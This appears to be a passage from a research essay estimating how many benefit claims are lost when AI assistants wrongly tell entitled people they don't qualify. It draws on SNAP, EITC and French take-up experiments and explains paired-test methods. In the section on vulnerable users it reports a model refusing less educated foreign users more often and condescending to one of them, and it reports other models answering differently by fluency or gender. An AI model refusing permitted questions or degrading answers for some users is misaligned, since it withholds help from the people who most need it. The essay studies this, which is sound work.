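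Each participant reads about a household much like their own, described in the second person ("You have two children and $6,000 in the bank"). Bean and colleagues switched to this form after small pilot studies. An invented household reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk that participants give up their own claims.

**Answers.** The study shows replies that real assistants gave to these cases, chosen to reflect how often each kind comes up. Picking only the most convincing mistakes would exaggerate the effect. The researchers assign participants at random to one of five groups:

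| Household in the case | Answer shown | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled | None | Shows what people would do without an assistant |
| Entitled | Correct "yes" | Shows how much a good answer helps |
| Entitled | Flat "no" | Measures the effect of a plain discouragement error |
| Entitled | "You may be ineligible" | Shows whether a hedge discourages as much as a flat "no" |
| Not entitled | Correct "no" | Shows whether people can tell a right "no" from a wrong one |

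If people give up as often after a wrong "no" as after a correct one, they are no better than the caseworkers at spotting errors.

**Intention.** Before and after the answer, participants estimate the chance that the household qualifies and say whether they would apply within a month. The two questions separate people who believe the answer from people who believe they qualify but can't face the form. The effect of a wrong answer on intention is then:

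effect = (after − before, with the wrong answer) − (after − before, with no answer)

Suppose 70 percent of each group would apply at first. The share stays at 70 percent with no answer and drops to 37 percent after a flat "no", so the effect is −33 points. If a correct "yes" raises the share to 85 percent, the wrong answer leaves it 48 points lower than the correct one. The first figure compares the assistant with no assistant, and the second compares it with one that answered correctly. The second is worth reporting as well as the first because a public agency choosing between two chatbots needs it.

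People who are asked the question twice may stick to their first reply to look consistent, so a random half of the participants should answer it only afterwards.

The study could also hide from some participants that the answer came from AI. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) did this with legal advice and asked people to rate how willing they were to act on it, from 1 to 9.

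Participants can then consult a second source, such as an official web page, a helpline or an adviser, and say again whether they would apply. Checking should take about as much effort as in real life, including the wait on the phone, or too many participants will check. If 60 people in 100 believe a wrong "no", half of them check, and four in five of those learn the truth, 36 still believe it.

Researchers can use fixed answers to study how people respond to what they read, but not what they would have asked. An extra group should therefore talk to a real assistant about the same household, so that researchers can see which facts people leave out and whether they notice the assistant's mistakes.

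**Correction.** At the end, every participant learns which answers were wrong and what the rule is. An adviser tells them what they themselves are entitled to and offers to help them apply. The researchers then ask again whether the household qualifies, to check that the correction worked, and contact participants a few weeks later. They need contact details from the start, because some people will leave early and could go home believing a false answer. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, 101 people dropped out after the opening survey.

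Participants also have to agree in advance to see answers that may be wrong. This will make some of them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study may understate how often people believe a wrong answer.

A study like this needs about 390 people in each of its five groups, or nearly 2,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 percent. It also needs several cases for each benefit, since people might react unusually to any one case.

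### Why intentions overstate claims

Many people who say they will apply never do. Saying so is easy, but applying for SNAP requires a form, an interview and many documents. Participants may also want to sound sensible to the researcher, and they answer while the study has them thinking about the benefit. A month later they may have forgotten about it. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about half of eligible people wrongly thought they were ineligible and would apply if they were certain they qualified. This is evidence that many people misunderstand their eligibility, but it can't be used to predict how many would apply.

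*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital experiment in China that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, across more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics, but it recommended tests without caveats. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on users are larger, at 27 and 16 points.

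The chatbot's advice therefore changed real treatment, although a doctor still made the decision. Patients with access to the chatbot also said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice, but the records show no material change in whether they kept appointments, bought their medicines or completed their tests. The survey samples were small, so the drop in stated intention is uncertain. A study that relied on the survey alone would have reported a problem that didn't appear in patients' behavior.

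The same gap can shrink the effect of a wrong "no". In the invented example, 70 people in 100 say they would apply with no answer, and 37 say so after a wrong one, a difference of 33. The number of lost applications depends on how many of them follow through:

| Follow-through among the 70 | Follow-through among the 37 | Applications lost per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 33 |
| 40% | 50% | 9.5 |
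| 40% | 40% | 13 |
| 40% | 30% | 17 |

People who still mean to apply after reading "no" may be unusually determined, as in the second row, or the answer may have shaken them enough that they quit at the first difficult question on the form, as in the last row. A vignette study can't show which is true. Because it also corrects the answer at the end, anyone who applies afterwards does so with the right information.

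An intention *not* to apply probably predicts behavior better than an intention to apply, because doing nothing takes no effort. Most of the 33 people who changed their minds would not apply, but many of them would never have finished an application anyway. To find out how many would have finished one, researchers need studies that counted real applications after people received information, or experiments inside a running service.

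## Estimating lost claims from experiments on information

It would be unethical to tell entitled people that they don't qualify for a benefit and count the lost claims, but researchers can do the opposite. They find people who probably qualify but aren't claiming, tell a randomly chosen group of them that they probably qualify, and check official records to see who ends up receiving the benefit. Because the choice is random, if a clearly larger share of that group claims, the information is the likely reason. The records show actual payments, so people who say they will apply but never do can't inflate the result.

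These experiments are the best available evidence on how beliefs about eligibility affect claims. But they measure the effect of telling people they are eligible, and estimating the claims lost to discouragement requires knowing the effect of telling people they aren't.

### Letters to older people in Pennsylvania

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania who were 60 or over and on Medicaid but not on SNAP. The two programs have similar income limits, so most of these people probably qualified for SNAP, though only an application could confirm it. In 2012, 42 percent of eligible older people received SNAP, compared with 83 percent of eligible people of all ages.

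In early 2016 the researchers randomly split the sample into three equal groups. A control group got nothing. An information group got a letter from the head of the state's Department of Human Services, which read "Good news! You may qualify for help paying for groceries". It gave the average SNAP benefit for older Pennsylvanians on the program, $119 a month, and the department's phone number. Recipients who hadn't called within eight weeks got a reminder postcard.

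The assistance group got almost the same letter and postcard, but with the phone number of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit. Its staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in the application for them, advised on documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

The table shows what had happened nine months later.

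| | Control | Information | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 27% | 30% |
| Applied | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Cost per extra enrollment | – | About $20 | About $60 |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |
| Enrollees on the $16 minimum benefit | 19% | 31% | 37% |

The letter nearly doubled enrollment, and adding help tripled it. The letter cost about $1 per person, or $7 with help, while a new enrollee received about $1,300 a year. About 90 percent of the effect remained after 23 months, so the letters mostly produced new enrollments rather than speeding up ones that would have happened anyway. Leaving out the postcard lowered enrollment from 11.2 to 9.2 percent, which suggests that some people had missed or forgotten the first letter.

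Most recipients never called. They enrolled at about the same 6 percent rate as the control group, so practically all of the effect came from the people who called. Of the callers, 23 percent enrolled with information alone and 45 percent with help.

The callers are the group in this experiment most like people who ask an assistant about a benefit, because they were interested enough to contact someone. Their age, health and other records suggest that, without a letter, they would have been no more likely to enroll than the people who didn't call. If so, about 6 in 100 callers would have enrolled anyway, and the letter caused the other 17 of the 23 enrollments per 100 callers. Across everyone who was sent a letter, it caused 5 enrollments per 100 people.

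### Who the letters brought in

SNAP pays less to households with more income, so the lower average benefits in the two letter groups mean the letters attracted people who were somewhat better off. Those averages include people who would have enrolled anyway. Excluding them leaves an average of roughly $78 a month for those who enrolled because of the letters, about half the control group's $146. About 44 percent of those who enrolled because of the letters got only the $16 minimum.

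Enrollees in the letter groups were also less sick, with an average of about 5.4 chronic conditions in each group, compared with 6.5 in the control group. They were more likely to be white (78 percent, compared with 71 percent) and to have English as their first language.

The 70 percent who didn't call looked needier than the callers, so the people who miss out are not all fairly comfortable. Their health care costs had averaged $13,656 in the previous year, compared with $7,316 for callers, and their predicted SNAP benefits were higher. The letters reached people who open their mail and are willing to phone a government number, and many of those in greatest need may do neither.

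### What a nudge is worth

More enrollment isn't automatically a gain, since applying takes effort and some people may have sensibly decided against it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo therefore set out a way to value a nudge that depends on whether the person had judged the benefit correctly. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. People apply if the amount they expect to get is worth more to them than the trouble of applying. The expected amount is the benefit multiplied by the chance of approval.
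2. A small nudge changes the decision only of a *marginal claimant*, a person whose decision to claim depends on a small change in information or effort. For this person, the expected amount and the trouble are about equal.
3. If marginal claimants had judged the benefit correctly, the nudge is worth almost nothing to them, because what they gain in benefit they lose in trouble.
4. If they had underestimated it, the nudge is worth the true expected amount minus the amount they had expected.
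5. The value to society also depends on what the government spends on the extra benefits and on processing the extra applications.

The researchers calculated this for two kinds of people. Someone in greater need would get $178 a month for 36 months, or $6,408. With a 75 percent chance of approval, the true expected amount is $4,806. Someone on the $16 minimum would get $576, for an expected amount of $432. Applying takes about five hours, which they valued at $75.

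If the time it takes to apply is all that deters people, those who don't apply must expect to gain no more than about $75. The needier person then underestimates the benefit by 98 percent and would gain about $4,700 from a nudge, while the person on the minimum underestimates it by 83 percent and would gain about $360. For each dollar the government spends on benefits and processing as a result of the letter, the needier group gains about 93 cents and the group on the minimum gains just over 50 cents.

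The researchers inferred the size of these underestimates from behavior and did not measure what recipients believed. People might instead know about the money but not claim it because they are embarrassed or dislike the process. For the needier group, that dislike would have to be worth about $4,700, which seems high. Surveys show that many eligible people don't realize they might qualify, so some underestimation is likely, but the 98 percent figure is best read as the result of a strong assumption.

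### Tax credits in California

Two studies of the Earned Income Tax Credit, both in California, had opposite results. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. They sent a second notice, a worksheet to sign and a stamped envelope to 35,050 people who had filed a 2009 tax return and seemed to qualify for the credit but hadn't claimed it, even after a first notice. They varied the wording and layout at random.

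Of those who got the standard mailing, 14 percent claimed. A cleaner notice or a shorter worksheet raised this to 23 percent, and putting the range of possible payments in the headline of the cleaner notice raised it to 31 percent. Attempts to reduce embarrassment or reassure people about the time needed and the penalties for mistakes made no difference. In accompanying surveys, people on low incomes tended to underestimate both their eligibility and the size of the credit.

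Everyone got some kind of notice, so the experiment can compare notices but can't show what would have happened without one. It shows that presentation can more than double claims among people with the same entitlement. Hedged answers such as "you may be ineligible" are therefore worth taking seriously, since changes in emphasis alone can affect what people do.

Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, ran much larger experiments in 2018 and 2019 and found no effect. Their six randomized trials covered about a million households and tested texts and letters about the federal credit and a similar state one. Together, the credits could be worth $5,500 to a single parent with two children who earned around $7,000.

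The six trials varied the sender, the design, the amount of money mentioned and the help offered. In one, the state tax agency sent letters to some of a sample of 204,285 households that hadn't filed a state return for three years. About 2.4 percent claimed a credit, with or without a letter. In another, county welfare offices texted people who received food benefits, sometimes with a personal estimate of their credit. About 10 percent of the people whose texts included links clicked on them, so the messages were reaching people. Still, none of the trials increased tax filing or claims. In the three largest, Linos and colleagues could rule out a gain of even half a percentage point.

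Some of these results are weak evidence about entitled people. Four of the trials used a marketing database with limited information on earnings and families, in which the average age was 60. Many recipients probably had no earnings and so weren't entitled to the credit, which means the messages couldn't raise valid claims among them. The two trials with county welfare offices used earnings records and are better evidence, but they were smaller, and in one of them 43 percent of people had filed that year's return before the texts went out.

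### An online calculator and a meeting in France

In *Take-up of Social Benefits*, Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025) tested information and help separately on French job seekers. They looked at 15 benefits, including income support, housing benefits and subsidized health insurance.

Of all these experiments, their information trial resembles an AI assistant most closely. In 2016 they emailed 20,000 job seekers a link to a government website that estimates which benefits each user can get and how much. Another 20,000 got no email. Of those emailed, 67 percent clicked the link and 18 percent completed a calculation straight away. The effect on take-up was small and not statistically significant.

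The calculator may still have helped those who finished it. If it made them 5 percentage points more likely to get a benefit, the gain across the whole emailed group would be 0.9 points. With 20,000 people in each group and about a quarter starting a new benefit, chance could produce a difference of that size. A large effect on the people who used the calculator is less likely.

The second trial began in late 2017 and had 54,418 job seekers in its final sample. About half were invited to a one-hour meeting, in person or by phone, with a social worker who would check what they could claim and help them apply. Only 21 percent of those invited had a meeting. Six months later, 27 percent of the people who weren't invited had started a new benefit. Those who were invited were 7 percent more likely to have started one, a gain of about 2 percentage points. Because the gain presumably came entirely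 from those who had a meeting, Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting made attendees 29 percent more likely to start a new benefit.

As in Pennsylvania, many of the people the offer could have helped most did not accept it. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting would have raised take-up of income benefits by 19 points among those who stayed away, compared with 7 points among those who came. The 19-point figure depends on a statistical model, since nobody could observe how a meeting would have affected people who didn't attend one.

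### Why the results differ

Prior contact with government, trust in the sender and the remaining paperwork could all explain why information works in some trials and not others.

| Trial | Earlier contact with government | What people still had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania letter | On Medicaid | Complete a form, documents and an interview | Enrollment of 11%, against 6% |
| Pennsylvania letter and help | On Medicaid | The same, with someone to fill in the form | Enrollment of 18%, against 6% |
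| IRS notices | Had filed a tax return that year | Sign and return a worksheet | Claims of 14% to 31%, depending on the notice |
| California texts and letters | Ranged from no recent tax return to regular contact with a county office | File a tax return | No change |
| French calculator | Registered as unemployed | Apply for each benefit | No significant change |
| French meetings | Registered as unemployed | Finish applications that the social worker could often start | 29% rise among attendees |

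Existing contact with the government can't fully explain why some trials succeeded and others failed. Linos and colleagues note that many successful trials involved people who were already dealing with the government, but their own texts to people on food benefits also failed, even though those people were in regular contact with the offices that sent the texts. Trust doesn't explain much either. When the researchers sent similar letters from the state tax agency and from a nonprofit, the agency's letters drew about three times as many website visits but no more claims.

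There is better evidence that paperwork reduces take-up. In the French meetings, the same social workers discussed all 15 benefits, but take-up rose only for those their own agency ran, where they could start the application on the spot. It did not rise for health benefits, which required an application to another agency. The gains were also larger for benefits with more complicated forms.

Earlier trials fit this pattern. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2018) describe one in the working-paper version of their study. Telling low-income families about financial aid for college had no effect on its own, but help with the application raised applications and attendance. In another trial, tax preparers in one California county offered people different amounts of help with SNAP. People were more likely to apply when the preparer filled in and filed the application for them than when they had to file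 it themselves.

The Pennsylvania letter worked without help even though a SNAP application is a lot of work, so light paperwork doesn't explain its effect. It may have helped that the benefit usually lasts three years for older households, or that most of the recipients were well chosen. So no single estimate of how information affects claims applies to every benefit, and an estimate for an assistant should start from a trial with a similar application process.

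### When the assistant never mentions the benefit

These trials apply most directly to omission errors. An assistant's mention of SNAP is much like the letter sent to some Pennsylvanians, so the difference in enrollment between people who got the letter and people who didn't is an estimate of the claims lost when an assistant never brings SNAP up.

In Pennsylvania the figure was 5 per 100 letters. Some recipients presumably threw the letter away unread, but people usually look at a reply they have asked for, so an omission by an assistant could lead to more lost claims. The 17 per 100 among callers is a reasonable upper figure where the assistant only gives information. The upper figure could be higher if the assistant would also have helped with the form, because 45 percent of callers who got help enrolled.

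The loss could also be close to zero. The California trials suggest that telling people about a tax credit does little if they don't already file a return. An assistant that leaves out the credit has still made an omission error, but few of these people would have claimed the credit even if the assistant had mentioned it.

### Whether a "no" matters as much as a "yes"

Even if a letter with good news raises enrollment by 5 points, a wrong "no" may not lower it by 5. In the Pennsylvania sample, only 6 percent of the control group enrolled, so a false letter could have lowered enrollment by at most 6 points. A drop of 5 points would have been almost impossible, because the letter would have had to put off nearly everyone who would otherwise have enrolled.

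Wrongly telling people who ask an assistant that they don't qualify can stop many more claims than sending the same message to people who would have ignored it, because those who ask are already thinking about claiming. The Pennsylvania letter's average effect of 5 points includes all recipients, most of whom never responded. Among people interested enough to call, nearly a quarter enrolled even without help.

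Someone told "no" also has nothing further to do, whereas someone told "yes" still has to apply, and more than two thirds of callers in the information group never did after the letter told them "yes". The burden of filing a tax return may explain why the California messages failed, but someone who was about to file could still be put off by hearing that it wasn't worth it.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's way of valuing a nudge supports the same conclusion, because a small nudge affects only people who are close to undecided. Someone who is wrongly told they don't qualify, and fully believes it, expects to get nothing, so even a little effort seems too much. The wrong answer can therefore stop a person who had correctly judged a benefit to be worth $4,806 and was about to spend $75 worth of time claiming it. An encouraging letter would have made no difference to that person, who was already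 going to claim.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. People may doubt the answer or check it elsewhere. Some would have given up during the application, and the state rejected about a quarter of the applications in the experiment. Others will claim a few months later when a friend mentions the benefit, so they lose only some payments.

Evidence on harder application processes is only partly useful for estimating how many claims are lost when AI assistants discourage people. Studies of office closures, for example, measure what happens when applying becomes less convenient, but a closed office doesn't lead people to think they are ineligible.

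### From a trial to a range

The Pennsylvania callers provide a basis for a rough estimate. If 100 entitled people asked an assistant about SNAP and behaved like the callers, 23 would enroll after a correct "yes". About 6 of them would have enrolled without any encouragement, and the other 17 would enroll because of the answer.

Now suppose that all 100 get a wrong "no" and never learn the truth. The 17 who needed encouragement don't enroll. The other 6 may apply anyway or may give up too. The wrong answer therefore means 17 to 23 fewer claims than a correct one. If the correct answer would have come with help on the application, 45 would have enrolled, so the wrong answer means 39 to 45 fewer claims.

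Some people will find out that the answer was wrong. If they then act as though they had received a correct answer, the loss shrinks in proportion to their share.

| Claims lost per 100 wrong "no" answers | Compared with a correct answer | Compared with a correct answer and help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns the truth | 17–23 | 39–45 |
| Half learn the truth | 9–12 | 20–23 |
| Four in five learn the truth | 3–5 | 8–9 |

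The middle row is the most sensible starting point. The caseworker experiment and the interviews with rejected SNAP applicants both suggest that roughly half of people accept a chatbot's answer. Neither study measured how many claimants later learn the truth, so the other rows should be reported too. In the middle row, an assistant that wrongly discouraged 5,000 entitled people would result in about 450 to 600 fewer claims than one that answered correctly, and 1,000 to 1,150 fewer than one that also helped them apply.

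The loss compared with having no assistant is harder to estimate, because it depends on what people would have done instead. If they would not have looked into it further, only about 6 in 100 would have enrolled, so a wrong "no" can prevent at most 6 claims per 100 people. If they would have phoned the benefits office and heard that they probably qualified, the loss is the same as in the table.

These ranges depend on several assumptions:

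- **People who ask an assistant are like the callers.** The callers were older people who responded to a letter. Someone who has just lost a job and asks without any prompting may be more determined to claim, in which case 23 in 100 is too low.
- **All the callers were entitled.** Some weren't, so the share of entitled callers who enrolled was probably higher than 23 percent.
- **A correct answer from an assistant works as well as the state's letter.** The result of the French calculator trial is a reason to doubt this. If a "yes" from an assistant persuades fewer people, the estimates are too high.
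- **The application is about as hard as SNAP's.** Where people only have to sign and return a worksheet, more of them would finish, and a wrong "no" could cost more claims. Where they have to file their first tax return in years, few would finish, and there are fewer claims to lose.
- **A claim counts as lost if the person isn't enrolled within nine months.** Anyone who claims later has lost only the payments in between.

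A count of lost claims also doesn't measure how much each one was worth. The people whom the letters brought in would have received about $78 a month, while those who enrolled without a letter received an average of $146. If an assistant fails to mention a benefit, the lost claims are mostly those of people who needed to hear about it. Wrongly telling people they don't qualify can also stop those who would have claimed anyway, who in Pennsylvania were poorer and sicker than the people who enrolled because of a letter.

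## Finding out who is deterred

A discouragement rate of 5 percent could mean that every entitled person has a one in twenty chance of getting a bad answer. It could also mean that most people get good answers while those with little English often get bad ones. Even if an assistant treats everyone alike, some people may lose more claims to its mistakes than others, because not everyone knows an adviser who would spot the error.

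Researchers can find out who gets more discouraging answers mainly by testing the assistant, but they need evidence about people to learn who gives up after getting one.

### Asking the same question twice

A *paired test* puts the same case twice with one detail changed, to see whether the treatment differs. To use one on an AI assistant, a tester would:

1. Take a written case in which the person is entitled.
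2. Write two versions of the opening question that differ in one respect with no bearing on the entitlement, such as the person's name or how fluent their English is.
3. Put each version in a new conversation, on the same day and with the same settings, with any memory feature turned off.
4. Ask lay readers who don't know which version produced each reply to judge whether it discourages a claim.
5. Repeat this with many different cases and count the pairs in which only one version got a discouraging reply.

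It is hard to vary who seems to be asking without also changing whether they seem eligible. Many non-citizens can't get SNAP, so an assistant might take hesitant English as a sign that the person is an immigrant and add a warning about immigration status. Testers can rule out this reason for the warning by stating in both versions of the request that everyone in the household is a US citizen. Some SNAP rules depend directly on age and disability, so testers can vary these only in households that qualify either way.

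Investigators used this method on people long before anyone used it on AI. In US fair-lending tests, for example, two people with matching finances ask the same bank about a loan. The investigators compare what the bank tells each of them before either applies, so they can catch a loan officer who talks one of them out of applying.

Welfare offices are a closer parallel. *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (Hemker and Rink, 2017) reports an experiment on all German welfare offices. Hemker and Rink sent requests from fictional people and randomly varied five traits, so they could estimate each trait's effect by comparing averages. They also coded what the replies contained, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind had only counted how many officials replied.

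According to a summary on the political science website PoliSciData, officials were just as likely to reply to non-Germans as to Germans, but their replies to non-Germans were of significantly lower quality. An experiment that only counted replies would have found no discrimination. The gap in quality appeared to be larger in locally run offices than in those affiliated with the national agency.

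Comparing only how often an AI assistant refuses to answer different groups could miss the harm done by the answers it gives. In the Open Data Institute's test, models almost never refused a question about UK government services, so nearly all the harm was in their answers. An AI assistant is easier to test than an official, who might get suspicious if they received two nearly identical letters.

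### Counting the pairs that differ

Suppose a tester puts 500 cases to an assistant, with version A in the English of someone still learning the language and version B in fluent English. The results, which are invented, are:

| | B discourages | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A discourages** | 40 | 30 |
| **A does not** | 12 | 418 |

The 458 pairs in which both versions got the same kind of reply can't show which version the assistant treats worse. The other 42 can. If fluency made no difference, each of those 42 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even:

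statistic = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

A statistic this large would come up by chance only about 6 times in 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.006). An exact calculation from the coin tosses gives about 8 in 1,000. Either way, the assistant probably discourages the less fluent version more often.

The test shows that a gap probably exists, and the tester should also report its size. Version A got a discouraging reply in 70 of 500 cases (14 percent) and version B in 52 (10.4 percent). The gap is 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.1 points.

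Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some cases are difficult however the person writes. If the tester had used version A for 500 households and version B for 500 different ones, the same two rates would have given a *p* of about 0.08, which most researchers would treat as inconclusive.

A single pair is weak evidence, because assistants vary their replies even when the question is identical. Sending version B twice for each case would show how often the replies vary in this way. If five pairs differ, all in the same direction, the exact *p* is 0.06, so at least six differing pairs are needed to get below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

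The cases also need to be different from one another. Rewording the descriptions of fifty households ten times each produces 500 pairs, but those pairs are not all independent. Testing ten different traits also gives ten chances of a false alarm. A common safeguard is to divide the cutoff by the number of traits, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005. The result above would narrowly miss that lower cutoff.

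### Users with less schooling or less English

The best-known study of AI models and disadvantaged users is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tested GPT-4, the 2024 version of Claude Opus and a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 1,000 multiple-choice science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each question followed a short biography of the user or came without one.

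One part of the study was close to a true paired test, because the biographies had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures.

| | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
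| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Less education lowered Claude Opus's score by about 2 points for the American and by more than 25 points for the Iranian. Testing education and nationality separately would have missed most of that. GPT-4's scores hardly changed here, though its science scores fell by 2 to 3 points with a different set of less educated users. Llama 3 8B did much worse with all four of these biographies, including the educated American's, so its low scores are poor evidence of bias against the less educated.

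Across the study, Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for others. A benefits assistant that did this would withhold information from the people who most needed it.

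None of the questions were about benefits, and some of the biographies are close to caricature. A Texan called Jimmy says, "I didn't get much schoolin', so my talkin' ain't always proper". Real users rarely introduce themselves like that, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that assistants with a memory feature can build a similar profile from past conversations.

The results are also older than they may seem. The models came out in 2024 or earlier, but MIT News' *Study* (2026) publicized the results in February 2026 under a present-tense headline about what AI chatbots do.

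### Answers that change with the user's earlier messages

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) asked AI models about benefits in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various AI models, from a dataset that records each person's gender, age and ethnicity. They added the same question to the end of every conversation, such as whether a low-income member of an American Indian tribe was eligible for a certain kind of financial assistance. Any difference in the answers therefore had to come from what the person had written earlier or from the replies they had received.

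There were 100 such questions, two for each of 50 US benefits. The person was eligible in one and ineligible in the other. Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers, and measured the probability that each model gave to each answer.

Both models were less likely to answer "yes" on eligibility for women and non-binary people than for men, although gender did not affect eligibility in any of the questions. The average effects look small. The scale on the published chart of benefit results is marked only to −0.05 in log odds, and a shift of that size would lower a 50 percent chance of a "yes" to about 48.8 percent. A shift that small would often leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, but it could matter in a service that answers millions of questions, especially in borderline cases.

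This result doesn't show that women got more discouragement errors, because Kearney and colleagues deliberately measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. The right answer to half of the questions was "not eligible", so fewer "eligible" answers for women could partly mean less false encouragement. Repeating the analysis on only the 50 questions about eligible people would settle this, and the questions are public.

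The design also differs from a strict paired test because the earlier conversations came from different people and covered different subjects. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity and type of conversation, but some people may have stated their gender outright, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of writing style. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users are weak evidence of how these models treat Black Americans.

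A tester cannot assume that a bias found in one area or model will hold in another. On legal questions, Llama 3 was more likely to give favorable answers to women than to men. Across all the groups in the study, the two models' biases on legal questions tended to be opposite.

### Newer models

The way people write still seems to affect the answers they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real users' requests for help with writing, at different levels of English, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The quality of the responses differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests but didn't copy their misspellings.

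In a paired test, a tester who makes one version by adding spelling mistakes to the other might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the assistant treats both groups alike. It would be better to ask people who are learning English to put the facts of each case in their own words, and then check that they left nothing out.

People who write in their own language can face a similar problem. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compares answers to the same questions in several languages, with ten answers per question from each model. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. An AI model graded the answers, so the researchers checked whether it was biased against Hindi. They translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, and the answers first written in English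 still scored higher.

Neither study covers benefits, and nobody appears to have repeated the MIT study or Kearney's on the leading models of late 2026. We therefore don't know whether those models wrongly discourage some groups more than others, although the paired test that would answer this is fairly cheap to run.

A paired test cannot measure the full gap in discouragement rates between groups, because it gives the assistant the same facts in both versions. In real life, someone who struggles to write English may leave out the fact that makes them eligible. Groups also ask about different benefits, and the assistant may know some benefits better than others. Measuring the full gap takes a sample of real questions from each group. If that gap is large and the paired test shows no difference, the assistant probably needs to ask better questions or learn more about certain benefits.

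### Two theories about who gives up

Economists have argued for decades about who drops out when claiming gets harder. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed in 1982 that hurdles such as long forms and queues can be useful, because the people who need a benefit least will be the first to decide it isn't worth the trouble. Finkelstein (2025), one of the economists behind the Pennsylvania experiment, works through the argument with a simple model in the lecture slides *Redistribution*.

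Suppose half of the people who could claim a benefit are in great need and value it at 100. The other half value it at 10, and each payment costs the government 50. If everyone claims, society gains an average of 55 − 50 = 5 per person. Now add a form that takes time and causes irritation, a loss of slightly more than 10 to anyone who fills it in. The people in less need stop claiming. Those in great need still claim, and each of them produces a gain of about 100 − 10 − 50 = 40. Averaged over everyone, the gain is about 20, four times as much as before.

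The result depends on the form being about equally hard for both groups. Let *k* be the number of times harder it is for the person in great need. A hurdle just high enough to put off the others then costs that person 10*k*, and the average gain is:

gain = ½ × (100 − 10*k* − 50)

| *k* | Cost of the hurdle to a person in great need | Average gain (5 with no hurdle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
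| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| More than 10 | More than 100 | The neediest give up first |

A value below 1 is plausible if the hurdle mainly takes time and people in less need have better-paid work to get back to. Behavioral economists think *k* is often well above 1. In a 2004 paper, Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir argued that hassles can deter the people a program is for, and Finkelstein gives the example of a 36-page food stamp application with confusing questions. In this view, poverty takes up so much attention that people have little left for forms. Finkelstein notes that direct evidence for this is limited. But even without this idea, the 1982 model gives the opposite result if the hurdle takes mental effort instead of time, as Deshpande and Li show in the appendix to their study of Social Security offices.

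The case for hurdles also assumes that the government would rather not pay some of the people who qualify. Anyone who thinks everyone who qualifies should get the money will count every lost claim as a harm, no matter whose it was.

### When Social Security offices closed

*Who Is Screened Out* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) tested these theories on US disability benefits. The Social Security Administration's field offices help people apply, though other agencies make the medical decisions. The administration closed 118 of these offices after 2000. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had just closed with areas whose nearest office would close more than two years later. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, so the areas with later closings show roughly what would have happened in the others if their offices had stayed open.

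After a closing, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16 percent. Both effects lasted for at least two years. The closings therefore deterred people who would have qualified more than people who would not. Comparison areas had about 40 applications per zip code each quarter, and about 22 of these (55 percent) succeeded. Drops of 10 and 16 percent would lower that success rate to about 51 percent.

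The drop in applications varied a lot between groups:

| Group | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| High school graduates | 7% |
| College graduates | 5% |
| Earned up to $5,000 a year before applying | 11% |
| Earned over $25,000 a year | 4% |
| Low severity (never approved) | 5% |
| Medium severity (approved only on appeal) | 34% |
| High severity (approved at first, might improve) | 17% |
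| Very high severity (approved at first, not expected to improve) | 3% |

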